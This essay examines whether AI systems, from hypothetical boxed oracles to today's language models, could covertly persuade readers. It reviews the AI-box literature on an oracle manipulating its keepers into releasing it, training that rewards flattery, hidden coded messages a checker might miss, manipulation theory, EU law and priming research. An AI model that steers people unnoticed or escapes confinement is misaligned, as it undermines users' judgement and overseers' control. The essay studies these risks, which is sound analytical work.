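# Could a capable AI hide persuasion in the text it writes?

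## An AI that only answers questions, and the worry about its answers

In writing about AI safety, an oracle is an artificial intelligence that acts on the world only by answering questions. It has no robot arms, no bank account and no way to give orders to other machines, and people decide what to do with its answers. Researchers have long discussed this arrangement as a way to use a machine more intelligent than its makers without giving it the means to do damage. The standing objection is that people act on the answers, so the system that words them has some influence over what people do. A capable enough system might word its answers to steer readers without their noticing.

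The name came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place. People reinvented the idea so often that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, devoted much of his essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) to it. He reports that they usually begin by arguing that an AI that only answers questions would need no goals, so nobody would have to worry about whether its goals were good.

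### Why answering looked safer than acting

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with other kinds of AI. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own, perhaps in pursuit of long-term aims. A genie seems more dangerous to own than an oracle. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a summary of the chapter for a reading group, explains that anyone willing to confine a genie tightly might do better to give it less access to the world and, instead of actions, ask it for blueprints, which people can read before they build from them. But Bostrom did not think this ranking was obvious. An oracle that works exactly as intended can still serve someone with bad aims, so much depends on who asks the questions.

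*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives two further arguments for the oracle. The first is that an AI with access to a factory would have countless clever ways of getting free, and physical confinement removes them all. The second is that an oracle's builders would have less to specify. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and environmentalists would each want different values in an AI that acts for itself, but the paper argues that they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Since human values take a great deal of description and "answer accurately" takes little, the paper estimates that a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to achieve, though it advises readers not to take the calculation too literally.

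Yudkowsky had already disputed that the description is short. He argues that an AI has to decide which lines of thought to follow, which information to gather, and which of all possible replies to give. He concludes that a system good at this is searching hard for something, whether or not anyone calls that a goal. He also doubts that builders could easily specify answering questions "the way the programmers meant them", because no natural boundary separates that category from similar ones. Others have held that an answering machine need not pursue anything. A taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, summarised in the LessWrong entry, separates oracles with goals from systems that only compute an output from an input. But the entry lists, as one danger of even a plain predictor, that its predictions could influence the people who read them.

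Requiring an oracle to answer accurately rules out false answers but can still leave it many true ones to choose from. Suppose a town council asks whether to repair an old bridge or replace it. One accurate answer opens with the price of a new bridge. Another opens with the story of a similar bridge that fell into a river, and gives the price at the end. A question's leeway is the set of different answers that would all pass as correct. That set is tiny when the question is the product of 17 and 23, and enormous when it is what to do about the bridge.

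### How an answer can act on the world

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly contained oracle can affect the world through its answers. Some of these effects need no skill with words. A forecast that a share will rise can make it rise, because investors who believe the forecast bid up the price. A design for a new machine could contain a flaw that no engineer finds. An economy could come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody dared switch it off.

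Other effects come from persuasion, meaning any communication that changes what someone believes or does. The fullest early treatment is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They borrow the term "social engineering" from computer security, where it means getting into a system by manipulating the people who guard it. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite the 2012 paper for a list of methods an oracle might use on its keepers: social manipulation, pretended benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers whose subtle effects on the world eventually lead to its release.

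*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford, calls social engineering the oracle's most dangerous tool and its fastest route to power. It compares the oracle to a committee of very clever and convincing people who work together perfectly and so fast that they can research and weigh every reply before the person at the keyboard notices a pause. Such a system could guess each person's weak points and find the argument that fits them. It could exploit rivalries between colleagues and gaps in an institution's rules. It could bribe selfish people, but unselfish people would also be vulnerable, because it could offer them a world without poverty, war or disease in return for more power.

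As evidence, the paper cites a game in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and other people played gatekeepers, who would receive ten dollars if they kept him in. He could only talk to them, and in three of five attempts the gatekeeper let him out. Five role-played conversations are weak evidence about machines, and Armstrong and O'Rourke describe such games as informal. Every gatekeeper also knew what Yudkowsky wanted and that he would argue for it. The games therefore suggest that a forewarned person can lose an open argument, but they don't show whether an AI's wording could influence someone without their noticing.

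The same is true of much of the 2012 account, because a bribe or a threat works only if the target understands it. Hidden persuasion is persuasion whose aim, method or effect the reader does not notice. Of the methods on the list, pretended benevolence and the subtly consequential answer fit this definition best. Hidden persuasion also overlaps with manipulation, which, roughly, bypasses a person's reasoning instead of informing it.

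A small formal model in Armstrong and O'Rourke makes the older argument's assumptions explicit. The oracle receives a question and chooses one output from *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ and *e*. The ordinary outputs, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, end the episode. Output *e* leads the humans to release the oracle, which gives it the highest reward available, so an oracle that maximises reward chooses *e*. This conclusion follows directly from the assumptions that some output would get the oracle released and that the oracle gains from release. Armstrong and O'Rourke adopt both deliberately, since a design that stays safe in the worst case will stay safe in milder ones, and they state that nobody knows how easily answers manipulate people. They also propose remedies, including a cap on how much an answer can contain.

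None of these writers concluded that the oracle was a bad idea. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously judged that oracles are probably safer than unconfined AIs. Yudkowsky was more critical, arguing that a box leaves humans, the weakest component, exposed because "human beings are not secure systems", even against one another.

### Answering machines that exist

Language models can now hold a conversation on any subject, which no machine could do when these arguments first appeared. A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word or word-fragment is. To answer a question, it treats the question as the text so far, picks a next fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. The *International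 AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes the stages in which developers set them. In pre-training, the model processes enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. In post-training, developers refine the result. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training then makes the kinds they preferred more likely and the kinds they disliked less likely. For mathematics and computer code, where correctness can be checked, developers can reward correct results directly. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The phrasing of an answer comes from the text the model learned from and the answers that training rewarded, and nobody writes it by hand.

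By the end of July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was reporting over a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Its later figure of 1.2 billion a week may count some people twice, since one person can have several accounts and devices. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* traces this problem to OpenAI's own research. Many of these people use ChatGPT much as the oracle's inventors imagined. In an interview summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said that requests people would once have typed into a search engine had reached about a fifth of Google's volume.

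These systems are not pure oracles, because developers increasingly connect them to web browsers, files and other software, which lets them act as well as answer. Even when they only write, they are less confined than the oracle of 2012 in one respect: the output channel, meaning everything through which a system's answer reaches people. The 2012 oracle was to have a guarded text link to a few wary keepers. Today's systems send free-form prose of almost any length straight to the person who asked. This is a wide channel, meaning that very many different answers can pass through it.

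### The argument in five premises

The concern about wording now rests on five claims, not on a story about an imprisoned AI talking its way out. The example of the council and its bridge can illustrate these claims.

1. Some text moves readers further than the reasons in it warrant. The councillors finish reading more certain that the bridge must go than the facts in the answer justify, and a different accurate wording would have left them less certain.
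2. A capable system could find such text. Out of all the accurate answers about the bridge, it could produce the ones with this effect reliably and not just by luck.
3. Readers and checkers would miss the influence. The councillors would not notice it, and neither would a person or a second program whose job was to review the answer.
4. Something would lead the system to write such text when asked for something else. The council wanted advice and did not ask for a push. The older literature mostly supplies a goal of the system's own, such as release. Another candidate is selection pressure, meaning any process, training on human ratings included, that favours some answers over others because of their effects.
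5. The way the question is put would not prevent it. The council could ask for the case on both sides, or follow the 2012 paper's advice and ask only narrow questions, and the influence would survive.

If all five premises hold, people who consult a capable AI about ordinary matters can end up believing or doing things because of how it phrased its answers, with no way of telling. The argument needs every premise, but it does not need the system to be conscious or to have a plan. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together only about a 33% chance. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Before language models existed, psychologists could already test whether wording influences people without their noticing, but whether anything would lead a system to write this way depends on how developers train it.

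A weaker argument still holds if some premises are only partly true. Influence that a trained checker would catch but an ordinary reader would miss would still matter wherever nobody checks. A push that shifts one reader in a thousand would be negligible in a council chamber but could have a large effect across a billion users. News aggregators have no goal of escaping, yet Armstrong and O'Rourke remark that they are already weak manipulative oracles, which keep their users by delivering news that reinforces what they think.

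### The thought that a clever system would understand the question

Much of the early worry about powerful AI resembled a fairy tale in which a wish is granted literally and ruins the wisher. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* mentions the golem of Prague in this connection, along with programmers' everyday experience of code that does exactly what they wrote and not what they wanted. On that view, people should phrase requests to an AI very carefully. *Superintelligence 15* summarizes Bostrom as observing that it would be nice to have a genie that tried to follow its owner's intentions instead of the exact words.

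Such care may be pointless with the system the five premises describe. To find wording that moves the councillors, it would need an excellent grasp of how they read, what they fear and what they take for granted. It would then almost certainly understand what they meant by a clumsy question about a bridge. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly argue, in the oracle's favour, that a sufficiently intelligent one could work out what its users wanted without being told, so people could use it even for aims they can only recognise when they see them. If that is right, anyone who fears the system's skill at persuading readers should worry less about loosely worded questions.

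An AI can know what someone meant without giving it to them. Yudkowsky asks whether the oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers and whether it cares about them as its users do, and answering yes to one question doesn't settle the other. An oracle that fully understood the councillors could use that understanding equally well to help them or to steer them. An exactly worded question may also have a use besides preventing misunderstanding, because it leaves fewer correct answers among which the oracle could find a persuasive one.

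## What manipulation means, and what it means for it to be hidden

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which forces them to act, but they disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three families. In the first, manipulators bypass or damage a person's reasoning. In the second, they trick the person into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or excessive fear. In the third, they apply pressure that falls short of coercion, like a teenager nagging for a new phone. No family covers every example, since nagging involves no trick and misdirection involves no pressure. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions could cover them all.

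The dispute over whether manipulation requires intent arises in all three families and matters a great deal for machines. People readily attribute intentions to one another, but nobody has settled whether a language model has any. A definition that requires intent therefore leaves open whether the model manipulated its reader, however strongly the text affected them.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

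Massimo Renzo gives one of the stricter accounts, in which manipulators intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons that person has. Marcia Baron's account is less strict. Her manipulator wants another person to do something and is reckless about how to bring it about, but need not be aware of having that aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne describes the case so that this seems to be the purpose of the presents, although Joan never consciously intends it. But Baron and Manne are both describing people, who have motives even when they are unaware of them.

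Other accounts define manipulation by the kind of influence involved, whatever the influencer's state of mind. Anne Barnhill defines it as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, typically in ways that are not in that person's interest. For example, a false belief falls short, as does an emotion that does not suit the situation. Allen Wood likewise wants the word to describe objective facts about a situation instead of expressing disapproval. On a view like Barnhill's, one could study an AI's answer and its effect on the reader without first deciding whether the AI wanted anything.

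Such a view counts too many things as manipulation. "Manipulative Machines", a chapter by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, discusses this problem. In one case, someone mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. The mud has produced a false belief, and perhaps needless worry, but it has not manipulated anyone. In another, a stranger happens to resemble someone's ex-partner. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short piece that shares authors with the chapter, tells this story about a man called Daniel, who suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk and relive the start of his old relationship. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants, bypassing his judgement, but has not manipulated him.

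Requiring intention again would rule out both cases. Pepp and colleagues propose a weaker condition, that the behaviour must occur partly because it tends to have that kind of influence. This also rules out both, since the mud isn't there because it fools people, and the stranger's face didn't get its shape because of its effect on Daniel. Whether their oracle that befriends its user meets the condition depends on why it writes warmly. If it does so partly because warm answers make users more willing to follow its suggestions, its friendliness meets the condition, whether or not the oracle has a plan. If it does so only because most of the letters it learned from were polite, the condition isn't met, even though the user may end up just as attached.

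A feature can exist because of its effect even if no one foresaw that effect. Some orchids resemble female wasps because orchids with that resemblance attracted male wasps, which carried their pollen, without any intent to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of an algorithm that tries out notifications and page layouts and keeps the ones that increase purchases or votes.

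A language model's output can meet the condition in the same way. If raters prefer answers that begin by praising the question, because praise puts them in a good mood, training makes such openings more likely. When the model later tells a councillor that her question about the bridge is excellent, it does so partly because praise influences people, even if nothing in the model represents that fact.

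But plenty of persuasive output would fail this condition. A model picks its words partly at random, so a striking phrase may turn up by luck. Or a model may have learned to give praise only because the accurate answers that raters rewarded happened to contain it. Stock phrases are less clear. Advertisers kept "while stocks last" because it sold things, and a model might now repeat it because it is common. The phrase's effect on readers helps explain why the model uses it, but only indirectly, and the condition as stated sets no limit on how indirect that effect may be.

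These differences lie in how the text came about, so nobody can detect them by reading it. An experimenter could retrain the model with ratings that praise cannot affect and see whether the praise disappears.

Klenk also defines manipulation without requiring a plan to manipulate. He treats it as careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method reveals any reasons to the other person. Training that pursues only high ratings looks careless in this sense, since no step checks whether a highly rated answer got its rating by giving good reasons. The carelessness could also belong to the developers, who might have taken more trouble over how their system influences people. That version still involves a human mind, and it places responsibility on people who can do something about the problem.

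### A definition for experiments and one for the law

Researchers who want to measure manipulation need a working definition before this argument is settled. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses El-Sayed and colleagues' (2024) definition of manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

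Akbulut and colleagues do not measure intention, although the word "deliberately" seems to require it. They count how often a model uses manipulative cues, which they call propensity, and separately measure how much people's beliefs and behaviour change after talking to it, which they call efficacy. The two measures correspond to two kinds of harm. A manipulative attempt always causes what they call process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate, even if the person is not swayed. It causes outcome harm only if it works and the change is bad for the person. Efficacy also includes changes produced by honest arguments, so they call it persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

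European law puts more weight on the outcome. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and one that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

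The Act does not define "subliminal". *Recital 29*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions audio, image and video stimuli that people cannot perceive. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* are broader and describe techniques that leave a person unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and opinions. A cleverly slanted paragraph could fit that description. Most of the Commission's examples, though, are impossible in a plain written answer, such as words flashed during a video, speech masked by other sounds, and faint touches. The example closest to prose is misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content.

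The European Commission takes a similar view of intention to Pepp and colleagues. It writes that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many of them or because they can "game" human feedback. The model that learned to praise its questioners would be a mild case of gaming feedback. The ban exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took appropriate precautions wherever significant harm was reasonably likely.

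Most everyday steering would fall outside the ban anyway. A council that becomes slightly too keen on a new bridge probably hasn't lost substantial judgement or suffered what the law counts as significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the guidelines, adds that an AI may appeal to emotions if it does so openly and gives accurate information. But accuracy alone is not enough. The Commission cites a consumer-law ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead if someone presents it so as to distort a decision.

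How courts would treat a chatbot's choice of words is therefore uncertain. The Commission's guidance does not bind them, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). A year after the ban took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum had seen no authority announce any action under it.

### Five things "hidden" can mean

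Some philosophers build concealment into the definition of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The usual objection is that the target of a guilt trip generally knows what is going on. Klenk argues that concealment is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

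Concealment matters to people who consult an AI, whichever side is right, because readers can't allow for an influence they don't notice. "Concealment" can mean at least five different things, and each requires something different of the reader. A gullible reader here is one who believes more than the evidence in front of them supports.

**An undisclosed aim behind open arguments.** An adviser recommends a new bridge to councillors and gives sound reasons for it, but does not mention that the builder is paying him. The councillors can check every argument he gives, but they have no reason to look for the ones he left out. Gregory Whitfield and Radim Belohrad both hold that what is concealed in manipulation is the intention, not the method. Even a careful reader can weigh each argument correctly and still not know to seek a second opinion. Several experiments have tested whether people notice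 such an aim and how they react when they learn of it.

**Selective or slanted true content.** An answer quotes three worrying reports by engineers and leaves out the reassuring ones. This can mislead even a perfect reasoner. Suppose the council thinks the bridge is equally likely to be failing or sound, and engineers have written ten independent reports on it. Each report has a 60% chance of being unfavourable if the bridge is failing, and a 40% chance if it is sound. Five reports are unfavourable and five are favourable, so a councillor who read all ten would still put the chance that the bridge is failing at 50%.

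Now the answer quotes three of the unfavourable reports. A councillor who takes them for a random sample multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each report. That gives odds of 1.5³ = 3.375 to 1, or a 77% chance that the bridge is failing. A colleague who knows that the answer would quote three bad reports whenever three existed learns only that at least three of the ten were bad, so she moves from 50% to about 54%. Both reason correctly, but only the colleague knows how the reports were chosen. Slanted content can therefore mislead a reader who reasons well, but only if she doesn't suspect the slant.

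**Persuasion can be spread across many small word choices, each innocent on its own.** The bridge is "ageing" rather than "long-serving", repairs "cost" money while a replacement is an "investment", and the old structure has "so far" carried its traffic safely. An editor could defend every one of these words. If they do influence the reader, they do so together, and there is no single sentence to object to. A perfectly rigorous reasoner would respond the same way to two wordings that convey the same facts, but people don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% fatality rate. So the method doesn't require especially credulous readers. A definition can't tell us how large the combined effect can become.

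Some manipulation relies on cues that people cannot consciously perceive, such as the word "collapse" flashed too briefly to be seen in a video about a bridge. This works only if the brain responds strongly enough to things a person hasn't seen, which psychologists have tested. Gullibility plays no part, because the viewer has no chance to believe or doubt the message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the popular picture of subliminal advertising as almost certainly wildly exaggerated. Ordinary text is also poorly suited to such cues, because the words stay on the page and readers can go back to them. Readers may overlook a pattern in the wording, but they could still perceive it.

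A coded message for someone who has the key is secret communication, not hidden persuasion. For example, the first letters of the sentences in the council's briefing could spell out the most it will pay, for a contractor who knows to look for them. The hidden part doesn't persuade the councillors, who only pass it on, and the contractor knows what he is reading. Such a message could do great damage, and a checker might well miss it. But showing that models can write coded messages does little to show whether they can persuade a reader who lacks the key.

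An answer can combine several of these, most easily the first three. A system with an undisclosed aim could select true facts that serve that aim and then choose words that also serve it. All three work on intelligent and attentive people, so advising users to read carefully would protect them less than one might hope. Learning how a system selects its answers would help them more, as it helped the councillor who stopped at 54%.

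### Whether the influencer would admit it

A common rule of thumb is that influence is suspect if the influencer would be unwilling to disclose it. The adviser paid by the builder would rather not mention the payment, and that seems to reveal something about what he is doing. Alan Strudler's account of manipulation suggests a related test, which concerns the influence itself. If it changes people's behaviour only as long as they don't know about it, he counts it as manipulation.

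The two versions can give different results. Suppose the councillors learn about the adviser's fee, recheck his arguments with great suspicion, and still find them convincing. He had something to hide, but his influence did not depend on hiding it. In the reverse case, a surgeon might openly explain that she says "90% survive" because more patients then agree to the operation, and some patients might still be swayed. The European Commission provides for this possibility in Recital 29, which covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist.

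Willingness to disclose has other weaknesses as a test. The nagging teenager passes it. Friends planning a surprise party fail it, though few people would object to what they are doing. The test also works poorly for small word choices. A writer could admit to each choice, such as "ageing" or "investment", without embarrassment, but the admission that matters is that all the choices push the reader in the same direction.

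A more basic difficulty with language models is that disclosing a reason requires knowing it. A person who flatters a client can usually say why, if pressed. A model that praises questions because praise once earned high ratings may contain no record of that history, and if someone asks, it may produce a plausible explanation unrelated to the real one. It would then pass the test through sincerity or ignorance, if those words apply to a model at all. The developers are better placed to answer. They can say, or find out, which effects on readers their training rewarded, and their reluctance to publish the answer would be the same kind of warning sign as the adviser's silence.

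The test can therefore help flag possible manipulation, but it doesn't define manipulation well. An influence that fails the test deserves a closer look. Passing is only weak evidence that an influence isn't manipulative, and that evidence is weakest when no one involved knows why the text was worded as it was.

### A true answer chosen for its effect

Suppose a smoker asks an AI how to quit, and four answers would all be true, useful and complete enough. The AI gives her the one that opens with a man who quit at fifty and lived to dance at his granddaughter's wedding, because readers of that answer are the most likely to set a quit date. She sets one. Nothing in the answer is false, she wanted to quit, and she would probably be pleased to learn how the AI chose it.

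Any wording has some influence, but choosing a wording for its influence still needs its own justification. One defence of the system is that it had to open with something. Defenders of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that lead people towards better decisions, make the same point about doctors, who must mention either survival or death first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

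The philosophical accounts differ on whether the smoker was manipulated. On Barnhill's account, she fairly clearly was not, provided the facts support the hope the story raises, because the result is in her interest. On Renzo's, she more likely was, because he counts it as manipulation to induce people to do what they have reason to do but for the wrong reason, and a stranger's granddaughter is a weak reason. Many people, however, see nothing obviously manipulative in graphic warnings about smoking, even when the warnings tell smokers nothing new. On Pepp and colleagues' account, the answer did occur because of its effect, so whether it was manipulation depends on whether a moving story is a manipulative kind of influence.

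Choosing words for their effect is not wrong in itself. Good teachers do it when they reuse the example that helped last year's class understand. It matters which effect guides the choice. A system that chooses words to help this smoker understand and one that chooses words to get her to act may well give her the same answer, word for word. Their answers would differ on other questions, such as whether to buy an expensive course of treatment that would do nothing for her. The first system would leave her less inclined to buy it, while the second, if its training had rewarded purchases as it rewarded quitting dates, would tell her another moving story. To find out which kind of system they are using, people have to compare its answers across cases where the facts support different decisions.

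## Whether wording can influence readers below their notice

The smoker at least knew that she had read a moving story. If some text could change people's decisions without their weighing it, careful reading would not protect them, and a system that found such text would not need arguments. Psychologists have looked for such influences since at least the 1890s, in recent decades often by showing people words too briefly to read. More recently, researchers have used computers to search for images, game moves and sentences that produce a chosen response in people.

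### Hidden messages in a cinema and on tape

On 12 September 1957, James Vicary, a market researcher, announced at a press conference that he had sold more snacks by using messages nobody could see. He said he had spent six weeks flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen of a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, during the film *Picnic*. Each flash lasted three milliseconds, according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, and one came every five seconds. Appel recounts in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* that Vicary claimed popcorn sales rose by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. By most accounts Vicary never flashed anything and made up the story to rescue his struggling business, but the public continued to fear subliminal messages.

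Companies later sold audio tapes with inaudible messages that supposedly improved the listener's memory or self-esteem. Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991), in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, gave such tapes to 237 people who wanted one of these benefits, and had them follow the manufacturers' instructions for a month. The researchers had swapped some of the labels, so some people who thought they were using a memory tape were using a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. Neither kind of tape had its advertised effect. People improved a little on both measures whichever tape they used, and more than a third believed they had improved in the way the label promised, apparently because of the label rather than the inaudible messages.

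### What hidden words do in the laboratory

Words that people do not consciously see can still affect them slightly and briefly. In a masked priming experiment, a word such as "doctor" appears for a few hundredths of a second before a row of meaningless symbols covers it. The participant then sees a string of letters in plain view, such as "nurse", and has to decide quickly whether it is a real word. People tend to answer slightly faster after "doctor" than after an unrelated word such as "butter".

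*Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, 2009) combines the results of such experiments from 1983 to 2006. It reports effect sizes, which express a difference as a multiple of how much the results vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. When participants sorted the visible items into categories, the average effect size was 0.80, across 88 experimental conditions with about 20 people in each.

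That average includes some tasks very unlike reading. Hidden symbols, such as digits, had an effect of 0.91, compared with 0.51 for hidden words. Items from small categories, such as months, had an effect of 1.09, compared with 0.38 for items from large categories, such as animals. The effect was also stronger when the same items appeared both hidden and in plain view. Participants may then learn to link an item with a response, so that the hidden item triggers the response without them processing its meaning. When participants had to recognise a word or read it aloud, the average was 0.47, a figure that Tressoldi (2012) reproduces in *Replication Unreliability in Psychology*. Ordinary prose uses a huge vocabulary and does not train readers to give set responses, so the lower numbers are the better guide to it.

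Even an effect size of 0.47 can reflect a tiny difference in reaction time, if people's times in these tasks are consistent enough. In five French experiments, for example, hidden words sped up judgements about grammar by between 3 and 16 milliseconds.

The effect also fades almost at once. Greenwald, who had tested the tapes, later developed a more dependable way to produce it. He explains in the University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) that the visible word has to follow the hidden one within a tenth of a second, and that participants have to respond under time pressure. According to the article, he sees unconscious thought as "a pretty dumb but fast processor". Such processing has little role when a council takes weeks to decide about a bridge.

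Psychologists still disagree about whether participants fail to see the hidden words. Van den Bussche and colleagues estimated that an effect of 0.44 would remain even if the words were invisible. To check visibility, experimenters usually ask participants to guess something about each hidden word, such as whether it was a noun or a verb. If the group does no better than chance, the experimenters conclude that nobody saw the words. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), in *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, pooled these checks from 16 experiments on grammar. Participants did slightly better than chance, equivalent to about 52 correct guesses in 100. Most of the experiments had missed this because they were too small. A dependable check would have needed at least 49 people, and the largest experiment had 39.

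Some evidence suggests that the effect doesn't come from glimpsing the hidden words. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* describes an experiment in which Kiefer compared participants who were better and worse at identifying the words. If glimpsing them caused the effect, it should have been larger in those who identified more of them, but it was, if anything, smaller. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues distrust this kind of comparison because, in the five French experiments, they found that neither the reaction times nor the guesses gave consistent scores for the same person. Such noisy scores can easily hide a real connection. Either way, the experiments show that hidden words can slightly speed up a simple judgement, but not that they can change anyone's mind.

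### Visible words with an unnoticed effect

Another line of research is closer to everyday reading. Participants clearly see certain words during an unrelated task, and experimenters measure whether the words affect what they do next. For example, a participant who reads the word "church" may start thinking about religion and behave differently without realizing that the word influenced them.

If these effects are real, they are large enough to matter. In *On Priming Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues summarise 352 results from 133 studies of words related to actions or goals, and report an average effect size of about 0.33 to 0.35. Taken at face value, an effect of 0.35 would raise the share of people who make some choice from 50% to roughly 64%. They judged that the tendency to publish positive results had inflated the average only slightly. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues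 (2023) extended the analysis to 351 studies and again defended the effect as robust.

An average of this kind is only as reliable as the studies in it. If twenty laboratories looked for an effect that does not exist, and only the two that happened to find one published, even a careful average of the published results would show an effect. Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016), in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*, found signs of this kind of selection in research on whether reminders of money change behaviour. They argue that it could explain why other researchers had trouble getting the same results when they repeated the experiments directly. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critique on a researcher's blog, argues that the evidence Dai and colleagues collected does not support their conclusion, and challenges defenders to show that priming works in the laboratory.

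The figure of 0.35 is therefore probably too high, though nobody can say by how much. The experiments also mostly measure what people do shortly after encountering a few words, whereas someone who asks an AI about a bridge reads hundreds of words about it, many of which give reasons. A stray "church" in that answer would compete with much more than it does in a laboratory.

### Images, games and sentences that machines designed

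Priming researchers mostly picked their words by hand. A computer can search through far more possibilities, and the clearest demonstration of what that achieves comes from images. A small change to one pixel of a photograph slightly alters the output of an image-recognition network. A program can calculate which way to change every pixel so that these effects all push the output towards the same wrong answer. The result is called an adversarial image. For example, an altered photograph of an elephant still looks like an elephant to a person, perhaps with faint speckling, but the network labels it a clock with high confidence.

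People seemed immune to adversarial images until *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that they made viewers with very little time to look err more often. Sceptics replied that much depended on how experimenters set up the task. Dujmović and colleagues found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance once they controlled for details such as the answers participants could choose from.

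In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people recruited online saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph, side by side, for as long as they liked. The photograph might show an omelette, but a program had altered the two versions so that neural networks would classify one as, for example, a cat and the other as a truck. Participants had to pick the version that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

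With the smallest changes, two steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, people chose the intended version on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A network not used to design the images chose it on 85.3%. The effect on people grew with the size of the changes and averaged about six percentage points above chance across all the sizes tested.

So an influence can reach people who have no idea that it exists, and a computer can design it without collecting any data about them. But it did not convince anyone that the omelette was a cat. People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even with changes eight times as large. The influence appeared when participants had to answer a question with no sensible answer, which left them little else to go on. The researchers leave open whether similar changes could make a politician look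 more trustworthy. Text also differs from pictures, because someone can shift a pixel by an amount too small to see, but even the smallest change to a sentence involves a visible letter or word.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied what people choose rather than what they perceive. They started with neural networks that model how a person makes a series of choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to run a game so that players would drift towards a target behaviour. When they tested it on real players, the adversary succeeded in all three tasks, which involved choosing between options, holding back a response, and making decisions that depended on another player.

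The adversary did this without persuasive language, by controlling what happened in the game and responding to each move the player made. A system can't adapt this way within a single written answer, but it can in a long conversation, where it sees how the person reacts to one message before it writes the next. The experiment is therefore better evidence about long conversations than about the wording of one reply, and even there it concerns only simple, repetitive choices.

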